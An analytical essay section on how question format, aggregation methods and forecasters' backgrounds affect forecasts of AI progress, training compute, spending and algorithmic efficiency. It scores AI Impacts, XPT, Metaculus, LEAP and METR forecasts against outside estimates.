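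The 17-year difference in 2023 is larger than the change that made that survey famous, a 13-year drop in the combined forecast since 2022. Anyone tracking changes in forecasts should therefore keep the form of the questions fixed. The wording didn't cause the 13-year drop. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions were the same as before, and even the later of the two dates in 2023 was closer than the combined date in 2022, which was 37 years away.

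Nobody knows whether forecasts of compute would move as much. If they did, the effect on growth rates would be large. Suppose experts think the largest training run will use 1,000 times today's compute in five years when they answer in one form, and in ten years when they answer in the other. The first answer implies growth of 4x a year and the second 2x. The real effect is probably smaller, because specialists know the past trend in compute, which limits how much their answers vary. Algorithmic efficiency has no agreed trend to limit their answers in the same way.

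The cause is also unknown. One possible cause is anchoring, as in O'Hagan's census question. Someone who reads "within 40 years" may assume that 40 years is a normal answer. AI Impacts could test this by asking another group about 3, 6 and 12 years instead.

### How the answers become one curve

Part of the difference may come from the analysis. Each respondent gives only three points, so in both papers Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to those points by adjusting its shape and scale.

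Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance of happening within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 40. The best-fitting gamma curve reaches 50% at about 52 years. That is 12 years after the last date in the question, in a period the respondent said nothing about. People who answer the fixed-probability question give their 50% date directly, which constrains the curve more at that point.

Under the gamma distribution, the event is also certain to happen eventually, which some respondents doubt. A few people in the 2023 survey wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. The researchers entered 100 million years for these answers and found that the exact figure made no difference.

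They then averaged all the individual curves year by year, giving the two forms equal weight. It's easy to see roughly what this does. Suppose each group's combined curve were exponential, the simplest gamma distribution, with 50% dates of 17 and 34 years. The average probability that machines have not got there after t years would be

½ × (2^(−t ÷ 17) + 2^(−t ÷ 34))

This falls to 50% after 23.6 years. The published date was 2047, or 24 years after the survey. One group said 2040 and the other 2057, and the researchers published a date in between because they had no reason to trust one form of the question more than the other.

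Zhang and colleagues merged their answers differently. They drew one curve from the median of the respondents' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters, citing evidence that this is more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. This method barely moved their 50% date but made the curve steeper, so the group looked more certain. Applied to the 2016 answers, it gives 2058 instead of 2061. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the merging require judgement calls. An elicitor who combines forecasts of compute growth has to make the same judgements.

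### All tasks and all occupations

Respondents disagreed far more when AI Impacts changed the description of the event. It asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation.

| Survey | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap | Occupations wait ÷ tasks wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
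| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap has shrunk since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer. As a ratio it has grown in every survey.

The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, or at most a little later, because occupations are made of tasks and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues call the opposite result surprising and say they don't know what explains it, but they mention several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be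 among the last to go. Thinking about surgeons may make full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to think about feasibility.

The last mistake has already appeared in print. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says that the occupations estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but under the survey question's wording it requires only capability. Language models drafted most of that report, but human researchers checked it.

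If the gap arose because respondents took "occupations" to include adoption, their beliefs may be coherent, and they were answering different questions, as experts do when they give "3x" and "60x" as estimates of efficiency. If a list of jobs was enough to add decades, respondents had no settled forecast and were working one out from whatever the questions brought to mind. The survey can't separate these explanations, because the instruction, the list and the definition all changed together. An easy way to separate them would be to put the four jobs before the tasks question for some respondents.

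The difference between answers to the fixed-year and fixed-probability questions is smaller but harder to explain away. Both groups saw the same definition of the event, and random assignment makes it unlikely that they held different views to begin with. At least some respondents' beliefs must therefore change with the form of the question.

The choice between tasks and occupations also affects which number gets quoted. The post *2022 AI expert survey results* reported a 50% date 37 years away and noted in the same sentence that this figure was biased because it left out the answers about occupations.

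If an elicitor shows experts the limits on money, power and chips before they forecast compute growth, going through the obstacles one at a time may lower their forecasts by more than the obstacles justify. It would help to ask half of the experts for the growth rate first and the other half for the obstacles first.

### Questions about past hardware and algorithms

Some other survey questions seem much closer to training compute and algorithmic efficiency. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade with only half as much of one input: researcher effort, decline in the cost of computing, training data, funding or algorithmic progress. Respondents thought that a smaller decline in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that less researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. They thought all five inputs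 mattered, and their estimates were fairly similar across inputs. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that cheaper computing is the dominant cause of progress.

It's tempting to turn these answers into growth rates. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the inputs don't affect each other, and "half" means half as many orders of magnitude. If compute grows by c OOM a year and efficiency by a OOM, then halving the growth of efficiency loses this share of progress:

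share lost = ½ × a ÷ (a + c)

With compute growing 5x a year, c is 0.70. An expert who says that 20% of progress would have been lost implies efficiency growth of 2.9x a year. An answer of 30% implies 11x, and 40% implies about 630x. Experts can't judge a counterfactual decade precisely enough for their answers to give a usable estimate of efficiency growth.

Answers above 50% don't make sense in this formula, but Grace and colleagues received surprisingly many answers of 100%, and also of 0%. They suspect that people misunderstood the question. Some high answers may be reasonable if less compute would also have slowed algorithmic progress, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, but then the answers no longer describe compute or efficiency separately.

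The units can also be unclear. For computing costs, the question specified that prices fell half as far on a log scale, so a 100-fold fall would become a 10-fold fall. "Half as much progress in algorithms" is vaguer, because it could mean reducing a 1,000-fold gain to 500-fold, which hardly matters, or to 32-fold, which matters a lot.

The price of computation is also different from training compute. On Epoch AI's figures, training compute has grown 5x a year and spending on training 3.5x, so most of the growth came from larger budgets. If the price of compute had fallen half as fast on a log scale while spending grew as before, training compute would still have grown 4.2x a year. Even with a perfect answer to the hardware question, we would know little about how fast training compute grows. Nobody can ever score the answers, either, because the questions are about a past that never happened.

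### The LEAP scenario question

A 2025 report of expert forecasts was flawed, although the respondents may have answered well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, is the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of forecasts by AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer.

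No measurement will show which scenario fits the world best, so the institute chose to decide by a vote of the LEAP panel. It asked respondents what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030. On average, experts answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these predicted vote shares as the probabilities that experts gave to each scenario.

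A reader commenting on the institute's online announcement raised two objections. The first was that panellists would choose the scenario that matched best, which is weaker than saying that everything in it will happen. The second was that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Somebody who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Another critic, who writes as titotal, raised the problem with the institute and published a full explanation. In November 2025 the institute reworded both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

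The correction can't recover the probabilities. If P is the chance that progress really is rapid, then

expected vote share = P × (share choosing "rapid" if it is) + (1 − P) × (share choosing "rapid" if it isn't)

If an expert thinks these two shares would be 80% and 10%, an expected vote of 23% implies a P of 19%. If she thinks they would be 60% and 5%, the same expected vote implies a P of 33%. Her answer also may not be an expected value. Suppose she thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario and a 77% chance that nobody will. Her mean forecast of the vote is 23%, but her median forecast is zero, and the question didn't specify which to give.

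Questions about algorithmic efficiency have the same problem. Researchers can't agree on the growth rate even afterwards, so an elicitor might reasonably ask Ana what Epoch AI will estimate it to have been. Her answer can be scored, but it will include her guesses about Epoch AI's methods and data, so the elicitor has to report it as a forecast of an estimate. If he needs her distribution for the growth rate itself, he has to ask for that as well.

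### Which form is better calibrated

The AI Impacts surveys show that answers depend on the form of the question. If one form systematically gives later dates than the other for the same events, they can't both be well calibrated. Grace and colleagues accept that this counts against the accuracy of their results. They also cite a more extreme case from the Forecasting Research Institute, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people had first seen the odds of other improbable events. Researchers with quantitative training may be less easily influenced, but this result is still a reason to be careful with questions like "How likely is growth above 50x a year?"

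This evidence doesn't show which form is better. Fixed values did slightly better in the laboratory, which weakly supports the later dates. The 2016 paper found no clear guidance on which form is more accurate, and Zhang and colleagues called for research on this question. Sarma and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field still lacks resolved forecasts for calibration.

The surveys' narrower milestones, such as winning at poker, can be checked sooner. Zhang and colleagues counted how many of them AI had reached by January 2022. The 2016 respondents had expected about 3.9, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7, and the actual number was two. The 2019 respondents had expected 1.65, and the actual number was one. These totals look reasonable, but individual dates could be far off. In 2016 the 50% date for beating human scores on Atari games was late 2033, but DeepMind announced that result in March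 2020. Even respondents surveyed five or six months before the announcement put the 50% date at 2024.

These counts combine both forms, and two or three events would be too few to compare them anyway. AI has improved a lot since 2022, so researchers could probably score many more of the milestones now and compare the two groups. They would first have to decide what counts as reaching a milestone. In the AI Impacts surveys, a milestone is "feasible" if a leading lab could reach it within a year of choosing to, which is hard to verify when no lab has tried. Zhang and colleagues instead asked when someone would reach the milestone and make it public.

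Such a comparison could still mislead. If AI progresses faster than nearly everyone expected, the fixed-probability form will score better simply because it produces earlier dates. After a long slowdown, the fixed-value form would score better just because its dates are later. The milestones also all depend on the same few years of progress, so they are far from independent tests.

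## Forecasts of compute and efficiency against what happened

Outsiders can score forecasts of training compute much sooner than forecasts of human-level AI, because they can usually estimate the size of the largest training run within a year or two. Between 2019 and 2023, at least three groups made such forecasts, each in a different format. Several missed badly. In most of those cases, the forecasters misjudged the current level of compute or its growth over the next few years, and a somewhat wider interval would still not have contained the outcome.

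### A workshop in 2019

In spring 2019 a small group of forecasters met online to discuss three fixed-value questions from Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. The questions asked whether, by 2024, the largest training run would have failed to grow 2x, 8x or 32x over some two-year interval.

The participants first agreed to count the operations in a single training run, regardless of numerical precision, and to date each run by its first public announcement. They then had two minutes to write down a first answer and half an hour to exchange arguments in a shared document.

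| Growth over two years | Same growth per year | First answers: chance that some interval falls short | Chance implied by 2012–2018 | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 10%–30% | 36% | Depends on the estimates used |
| 8x | 2.8x | 40%–60% | about 64% | Yes |
| 32x | 5.7x | 60%–90% | 84%–96% | Yes |

The table leaves out the ranges that one person gave instead of single probabilities (30% to 65%, 60% to 85% and 70% to 92%). That person doubted the trend would continue and came closest to being right.

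The fourth column uses a base rate from the participants' own notes, which covered five two-year periods between 2012 and 2018. The record grew at least 2x in four of them, at least 10x in three, and at least 32x in one or two, so a single period fell short of 10x about 40% of the time. Two separate periods fit between spring 2019 and 2024, so the chance that at least one falls short is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The real chance is higher because an interval can start on any date. Most participants' forecasts were below 64%, perhaps because they were thinking about a typical interval when the question was about the worst one. One participant asked whether to count five-year periods that contain a bad interval, but nobody worked out the answer.

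The starting record was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which used about 1,800 petaFLOPS-days in 2017 (one petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 3,600 in 2020, and no larger training run was known by spring 2021. The record had grown only about 2x in two years, which settles the questions about 8x and 32x growth. The 2x question is too close to call on these figures, because a slightly different estimate for either model would decide it.

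The participants had also misjudged the recent past. They estimated that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program of January 2019, took 10,000 to 25,000 petaFLOPS-days to train, and concluded that training compute was still growing 10x a year. Hadshar quotes a later estimate by Ajeya Cotra of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1,500 petaFLOPS-days, which would have been too little to set a record.

These answers are hard to use as a prior for growth, because someone can have the right average rate and still give a low probability to an event that depends on the slowest two years. One participant expected hardware to improve 2x a year and investment to grow 2x a year, so 4x a year in total, or 16x in two years. He therefore gave the 8x question a probability below 50% and the 32x question a probability above 50%. His growth rate was quite accurate. By December 2023 the record was Google's Gemini Ultra, at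 about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so growth since spring 2019 had averaged about 3.4x a year, or nearly 12x every two years. The 8x event still happened, because new records arrive in jumps and there was a long gap after 2017.

### Spending, prices and efficiency in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate as well as accuracy itself. Three of the questions were about compute and efficiency:

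- how much the largest AI experiment would spend on compute by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050
- the lowest price of one GFLOPS (a billion operations per second) on a widely used processor at the same dates
- how much more efficient training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, would be by the end of 2024 and 2030 than it was for AlexNet, a neural network from 2012

For each date, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. Each question had 31 or 32 answers from superforecasters and 14 to 19 from experts, of whom only five to seven were AI specialists.

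The tournament didn't ask for growth rates. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, worked them out from the levels and set them beside the ranges that Epoch AI had extrapolated from past trends for its 2023 timelines model:

| Growth per year | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run, 2024–2050 | 6.4%–11% | 5.7%–19.5% | 34%–91.4% |
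| Efficiency, 2024–2030 | 0.09–0.2 OOM (1.2x–1.6x) | 0.15–0.23 OOM (1.4x–1.7x) | 0.21–0.65 OOM (1.6x–4.5x) |

The ranges for spending don't overlap. In a timelines model, Epoch AI's default inputs gave a median date of 2036 for AI that transforms the economy. Using the experts' growth rates and spending levels changed the date to 2052, and using the superforecasters' changed it to 2065. Spending growth accounted for more of the difference than anything else.

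We can use the price question to estimate how fast superforecasters expected training compute to grow. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar infers that their median forecast has the price of computing halving every 4.1 years, so a dollar buys 18% more compute each year. Their median forecast for spending doubles every 8.4 years, or grows 8.6% a year. Together, these imply that training compute grows about 1.3x a year, whereas Epoch AI reports growth of 5x a year since 2020.

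That comparison is a little unfair, because the forecasts run to 2050 and no one expects growth of 5x a year to last that long. Epoch AI's range, in turn, doesn't work as a forecast to 2050. If spending started at $60 million and grew 91.4% a year until then, the largest run would cost about $1.3 quadrillion, more than ten times the size of the world economy. A range based on recent growth and a 26-year average measure different things, so some of the gap between 11% and 34% is not disagreement.

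### Why the inferred ranges are not 90% intervals

Hadshar labels the tournament's ranges as 90% intervals but warns that they aren't directly comparable to Epoch AI's. She calculated each end of a range as the growth between matching percentiles of the two levels, the shortcut that assumes perfect correlation. Each percentile is also a median across forecasters, so the ranges reflect how uncertain a typical participant was but not how much participants disagreed.

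The shortcut made the superforecasters look more certain than they were, but it doesn't explain why their growth rates were so low. Their 5th and 95th percentiles for spending were about $10 million and $70 million in 2024, and the inferred growth rates imply about $50 million and $1 billion in 2050. If spending in the two years were uncorrelated, which is the widest plausible case, a 90% interval for growth would run from about 1% to 16% a year. That is more than three times as wide as the published range, but its upper end is still well below 34%.

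The efficiency range is more affected because it covers only six years. Nobody had updated the official record since May 2019, so participants were uncertain about 2024 as well as 2030. Subtracting the 2024 percentiles from the matching 2030 percentiles cancels much of that uncertainty.

### Why forecasters expected a slowdown

Many participants thought that spending had already stopped growing. One team wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another noted that the old trend implied an experiment costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Large technology companies were cutting costs. DeepMind's recent Chinchilla results suggested that developers had been making models too large for the available text, and one team concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Others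 expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the cost of bigger models, or suspected that researchers had recently been spending money to show off.

Those arguments were reasonable given the public information, but some important information was secret. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train by August 2022, two months before the tournament closed, but OpenAI didn't release the model until March 2023. As Hadshar points out, the superforecasters' median of $35 million for the end of 2024 was already too low when they submitted it. The question counted unreleased models, and Cotra had argued in 2020 that the largest unreleased runs might be two to eight times as big as published ones. Some participants pointed out that the most expensive experiments might not be public, but they gave this as a reason for lower forecasts, which makes little sense if unreleased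 models count.

Discussion didn't correct the error either. The experts first forecast much higher spending than the superforecasters did, then lowered their forecasts after the two groups exchanged arguments. The superforecasters raised theirs, but by less.

When forecasting efficiency, participants knew that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Some expected progress to slow because developers cared more about size or accuracy than efficiency, or because an image classifier might need some minimum amount of computation. Others noticed that nobody had submitted an entry to OpenAI's public efficiency leaderboard. One team wrote, "A rate of 44X is often very hard to sustain", but 44x was the total over seven years. The annual rate was 0.235 OOM, or 1.7x, which sounds much less exceptional. Growth at that rate would still have been above the top of both groups'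 ranges, though only just above the experts'.

Another team extrapolated the trend but started it too late. They multiplied 44 by four years of growth to get 382 for the end of 2024. But the 44 dated from May 2019, so they needed about five and a half years of growth, which gives about 900 at the same rate. The mistake would not change their growth rate from 2024 to 2030, but it made their 2024 level less than half of what their method implied.

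### Scoring the tournament's forecasts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The AI results it describes are for three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where progress was faster than participants expected. It doesn't give scores for spending, the price of computing or ImageNet efficiency. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Until there are official results, the 2024 forecasts have to be compared with outside estimates:

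| Superforecasters' forecast for the end of 2024 | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending on the largest run | $10 million | $35 million | $70 million | $82 million–$117 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.6 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 4.2 × 10^18 (in 2023) |

The spending estimate extrapolates from Epoch AI's figure of $61 million for the largest training run of 2023. One more year of growth at 34% to 91.4% gives the range in the table, and even the low end is above the superforecasters' 95th percentile. The result for prices is clearer, because Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already six times the superforecasters' median for 2024 and nearly three times the most favourable end of their interval.

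The ends of these intervals are medians across forecasters, so if the outcome is above the median 95th percentile, at least half of the group gave a 95th percentile that was too low. On each of these two questions, therefore, at most half of the superforecasters' 90% intervals contained the outside estimate.

In both cases the error came more from the median than from the spread. The experts' median forecast for spending in 2024 was $60 million. If the superforecasters had used that median and still set their 95th percentile at twice the median, it would have been $120 million, high enough to cover the whole range in the table.

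The price forecasts went wrong because of bad data. According to one team's summary, quoted by Hadshar, five of its eight forecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and so predicted future prices that were worse than those already achieved. Including the current price in the question could have prevented most of this error. The rate of improvement inferred from the forecasts was much more accurate. The superforecasters' range for the halving time was 2.6 to 7.5 years, which includes the three years implied by Epoch AI's trend of 0.1 OOM a year for the best graphics processors.

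No one can properly score the efficiency forecasts yet, because they cover growth up to 2030 and the measurements the question depends on haven't been kept up to date. The evidence so far suggests they were too low. In December 2022, two months after the tournament closed, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that efficiency in computer vision had been improving by 0.4 OOM a year (80% interval 0.35 to 0.75). That is 2.5x a year, against the 1.7x that participants took as the historical trend. Estimates for language models are mostly higher still, but language is a different task, so they don't rule out a slowdown on ImageNet.

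The institute also compared participants with a formula that continued the past trend. Across the resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat it. For spending on AI, the formula would have worked only with a long enough history. Someone who extrapolated from the few years before 2022 could have concluded, as one team did, that costs were flat.

### Metaculus and the largest training run

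In a group of questions, Metaculus asked users directly how much compute the largest training run to date would have used, in petaFLOPS-days, as of different dates. Users gave a full probability distribution for each date, and Metaculus published the combined quartiles. The question for January 2022 closed about a year before that date, and the one for February 2023 closed in April 2021.

| Date | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Recorded result |
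|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 7,700 | 17,000 | 37,300 | 13,500 |
| February 2023 | 26,900 | 57,300 | 116,700 | 31,700 |

The first row is the ordinary community forecast. The second gives more weight to users with good records, although the two versions were similar for January 2022.

Both results fall between the forecast quartiles. Measured from GPT-3, the largest known run when the questions closed, the median forecasts imply growth of 4.7x a year for the first period and 4.5x for the second. Recorded growth was 3.7x and 3.3x. The forecasts were good, though their medians were slightly too high, and the first-year quartiles of 2.1x and 10.3x show a sensible amount of doubt.

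The second result, however, depends on counting only runs that were public. GPT-4 had finished training before February 2023 but wasn't announced until March. It used more than 10^25 FLOP, which is at least 116,000 petaFLOPS-days. Counting it would move the outcome from just above the forecast's 25th percentile to the 75th percentile or beyond. The forecast therefore looks slightly too high for the largest announced run but too low for the largest completed run. Modelling AI progress requires knowing the largest completed run, but forecasting sites can usually resolve questions only about announced ones.

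Metaculus users were much less certain about the more distant dates in the same group. Their quartiles were 45-fold apart for one date and about 140-fold apart for another, compared with less than five-fold for January 2022.

Metaculus also forecast training compute for Our World in Data, a website of long-run statistics, and published the results in February 2023. It ran one tournament open to all its users and another for professionals drawn from its most accurate 2%. The medians below come from a summary written by a language model, so anyone relying on them should check them against the original report.

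| | Largest run in 2023 (FLOP) | Largest run in 2025 (FLOP) | Growth per year between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 6.5 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 2.1x |
| Public tournament | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2.3x |
| Later estimates | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.2x |

If the summary is right, the professionals' median forecast for 2025 was too low by a factor of 17, and the public's by a factor of about eight. Most of the professionals' error came from starting at too low a level. They were already low by a factor of eight for 2023, the year they published, and underestimating growth after that added only another factor of two. They answered a few weeks before GPT-4 came out, when the largest known run was about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. An elicitor who looked only at the 2025 figures would mistakenly attribute most of the error to underestimated growth.

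Medians alone can't show whether an interval would have contained the outcome, but a symmetric interval around the professionals' median could have contained it only by including impossible values. To reach 5 × 10^26, the interval would have had to extend a factor of 17 above the median and the same factor below it, to 1.7 × 10^24. That is below the existing record, and a record can't fall. The professionals needed a higher median or a much longer upper tail. The public's median was high enough that a symmetric interval could have reached the outcome without including impossible values.

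### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Her conservative figure was $300 million, and in 2022 she said a $1 billion run by 2025 had become less likely. Hadshar compares these forecasts with the tournament's. By 2023, neither set looked accurate.

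Grok 4, released in July 2025, gives a rough test. At Epoch AI's 2023 figure of 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, its training compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $120 million if the chips always ran at full speed. Developers usually get between a third and a half of full speed, which raises the cost to $240–360 million. If chips improved at the usual rate between 2023 and 2025, the range falls to $150–230 million. These figures cover only chips, not electricity, buildings or staff.

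On this estimate, Cotra's best guess was too high by a factor of about three to seven, and her conservative figure was close. Epoch AI's range for spending growth, 34% to 91.4% a year, gives $110 million to $223 million for 2025 when applied to $61 million in 2023. The estimate for Grok 4 is inside or somewhat above that range, depending on the price of chips. The superforecasters' median looks least accurate. It put spending in 2050 at about $300 million, which would be right only if the cost of the largest run stayed roughly where it is for the next 25 years.

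The trend in compute is harder to test for 2026. At 5x a year, the record should have risen from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 to about 2.5 × 10^27 a year later, but in 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Growth may have paused, as it did after 2017, or a company may have trained a larger model without disclosing it, as OpenAI did in 2022. If the forecast were scored today, the result would probably depend as much on what companies disclose as on how fast compute grew.

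MIRI's 2025 forecast that efficiency would grow 20x in a year can soon be checked. Its 80% interval, from 2x to 200x, contains nearly every published central estimate, including 2.5x and 60x. The result will almost certainly fall within that interval, whichever method researchers use to measure efficiency, so it will provide very little evidence about whether 20x was the right central estimate.

### How much a few outcomes can prove

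By early 2023 the Metaculus record seemed to show a clear bias. Ten of its 2021 forecasts on computing hardware had resolved, and six of the outcomes fell between the quartiles, which is about right for 50% intervals. But the outcome was below the median in all eight questions that weren't about the American share of the world's supercomputing power. Forecasters had overestimated the size of training runs, the speed of supercomputers and the value for money of graphics cards. If the eight outcomes were independent and the medians unbiased, the chance of all eight falling below the median would be 1 in 256.

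The eight forecasts weren't independent. Two were about how much graphics performance a dollar would buy. For June 2021 the quartiles were 61 and 66 benchmark points per dollar, and the outcome was 41. For January 2022 the quartiles were 64 and 74, and the outcome was 23. Both forecasts were too high because of the same rise in prices, caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Three more of the eight were about the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers at different dates, so they largely measured the same thing.

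A forecaster who had learned from those eight results would have lowered her estimates just before the largest rise in AI spending so far. The forecasts made in 2022 and early 2023 were then too low. Adding a fixed upward correction to every compute forecast now would repeat the same mistake in the other direction.

Two misses are weaker evidence of overprecision when they share a cause. Suppose forecasters are either calibrated, so that their 90% intervals miss 10% of the time, or overprecise, so that they miss 50% of the time. One miss is five times as likely if they are overprecise, and two independent misses are 25 times as likely. If the same event caused both misses, the ratio stays at five. The tournament's misses on spending and on prices had fairly separate causes, a secret training run and an outdated web page, so together they count for more than one miss. The low forecasts of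 spending in the tournament and of compute in the Metaculus report count for little more than one, because GPT-4 and the boom that followed ChatGPT explain most of both.

Having many forecasters isn't enough to estimate a hit rate for the five-quantile format. The 32 superforecasters who answered the spending question were all judged by the same few training runs, and they had discussed their answers in teams. Their results do show that skilled people using the format can all miss in the same direction.

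We can't rank the formats from this record either. The workshop used fixed values, the tournament used quantiles and Metaculus collected whole distributions, but they asked different people different questions in different years. Metaculus forecasts, all collected on the same website, did well on 2022 and apparently badly on 2025, which suggests that timing mattered more than format. Asking the tournament's participants for "a best guess, within a factor of 2" would not have given them the information they lacked about GPT-4.

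## How forecasters' backgrounds change their answers

A forecaster who knows how fast developers are building data centres may give a better answer than one who doesn't, whatever the question format. AI specialists tend to forecast faster progress than superforecasters or the public. But answers vary much more within each group than the typical answers differ between groups, and specialists haven't been clearly more accurate overall.

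### Accuracy in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on the 38 questions with known outcomes, which covered AI, climate technology and weapons. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the 3rd percentile.

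On AI, the experts did better. The table shows how much probability each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
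| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Rapid progress in AI reasoning and language explains all four outcomes, so together they are little more evidence for the experts' forecasts than one outcome would be. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1.

Experts also expected faster change than superforecasters did in climate technology, which made them less accurate there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. With four related outcomes, we can't tell whether the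 AI experts knew more about AI or shared a general optimism about technology that happened to match progress in AI better than in hydrogen.

### A pilot survey on effective compute

The closest comparison of how forecasters with different backgrounds predict growth in effective compute is a 2025 pilot by METR (which tests what AI systems can do) and the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters for the probability of a "threefold acceleration", meaning that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

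This means three times as many orders of magnitude a year. Suppose that in those six years training compute grew 5x a year and efficiency 3x, so effective compute grew 15x a year, or about 11 million-fold in total (15^6). Matching that in two years would require growth of about 3,400x a year (15^3). Someone who took "threefold" to mean three times the growth factor would calculate only 45x a year.

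The threshold also depends on how fast efficiency grew in the past. If it grew 10x a year instead of 3x, effective compute grew 50x a year, and the threshold rises to 125,000x. Two forecasters who expect the same future growth could therefore give different probabilities because they disagree about past growth.

For their definition, the organisers asked participants to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value, because no single benchmark can compare models of such different ability. They also specified that a team using the older algorithms would get about three months to adapt them to the extra compute. Even so, METR found signs in the written explanations that some participants had understood the concepts differently.

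The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that improvements in post-training were the most likely to speed up. The organisers then asked them to suppose that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median became 20.5% and the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which closed most of the gap. Supposing good results on day-long research tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected them by 2027.

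The groups in the pilot were further apart under a different assumption, that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The groups also disagreed about the consequences. Experts gave median probabilities above 18% to each of four extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, while superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Telling both groups to assume a threefold acceleration didn't close this gap, partly because the experts generally took it to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, but the superforecasters were split on that.

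With only eight experts, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person's answer could change it a lot. METR warns that some of the medians are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The experts also weren't a typical sample of AI researchers. The organisers invited people with experience of either AI research or forecasting AI progress, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. The gap between 20% and 8% is too uncertain to use to correct either group's forecasts.

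### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The institute's LEAP survey is much larger. Its first three waves, in 2025, had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compares the three groups' answers on 68 forecasts where it is clear whether a higher or lower number means more AI progress, counting each date and percentile as a separate forecast.

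| Compared with experts | Expected less progress | No significant difference | Expected more progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 26% | 69% | 4% |
| Public | 71% | 9% | 21% |

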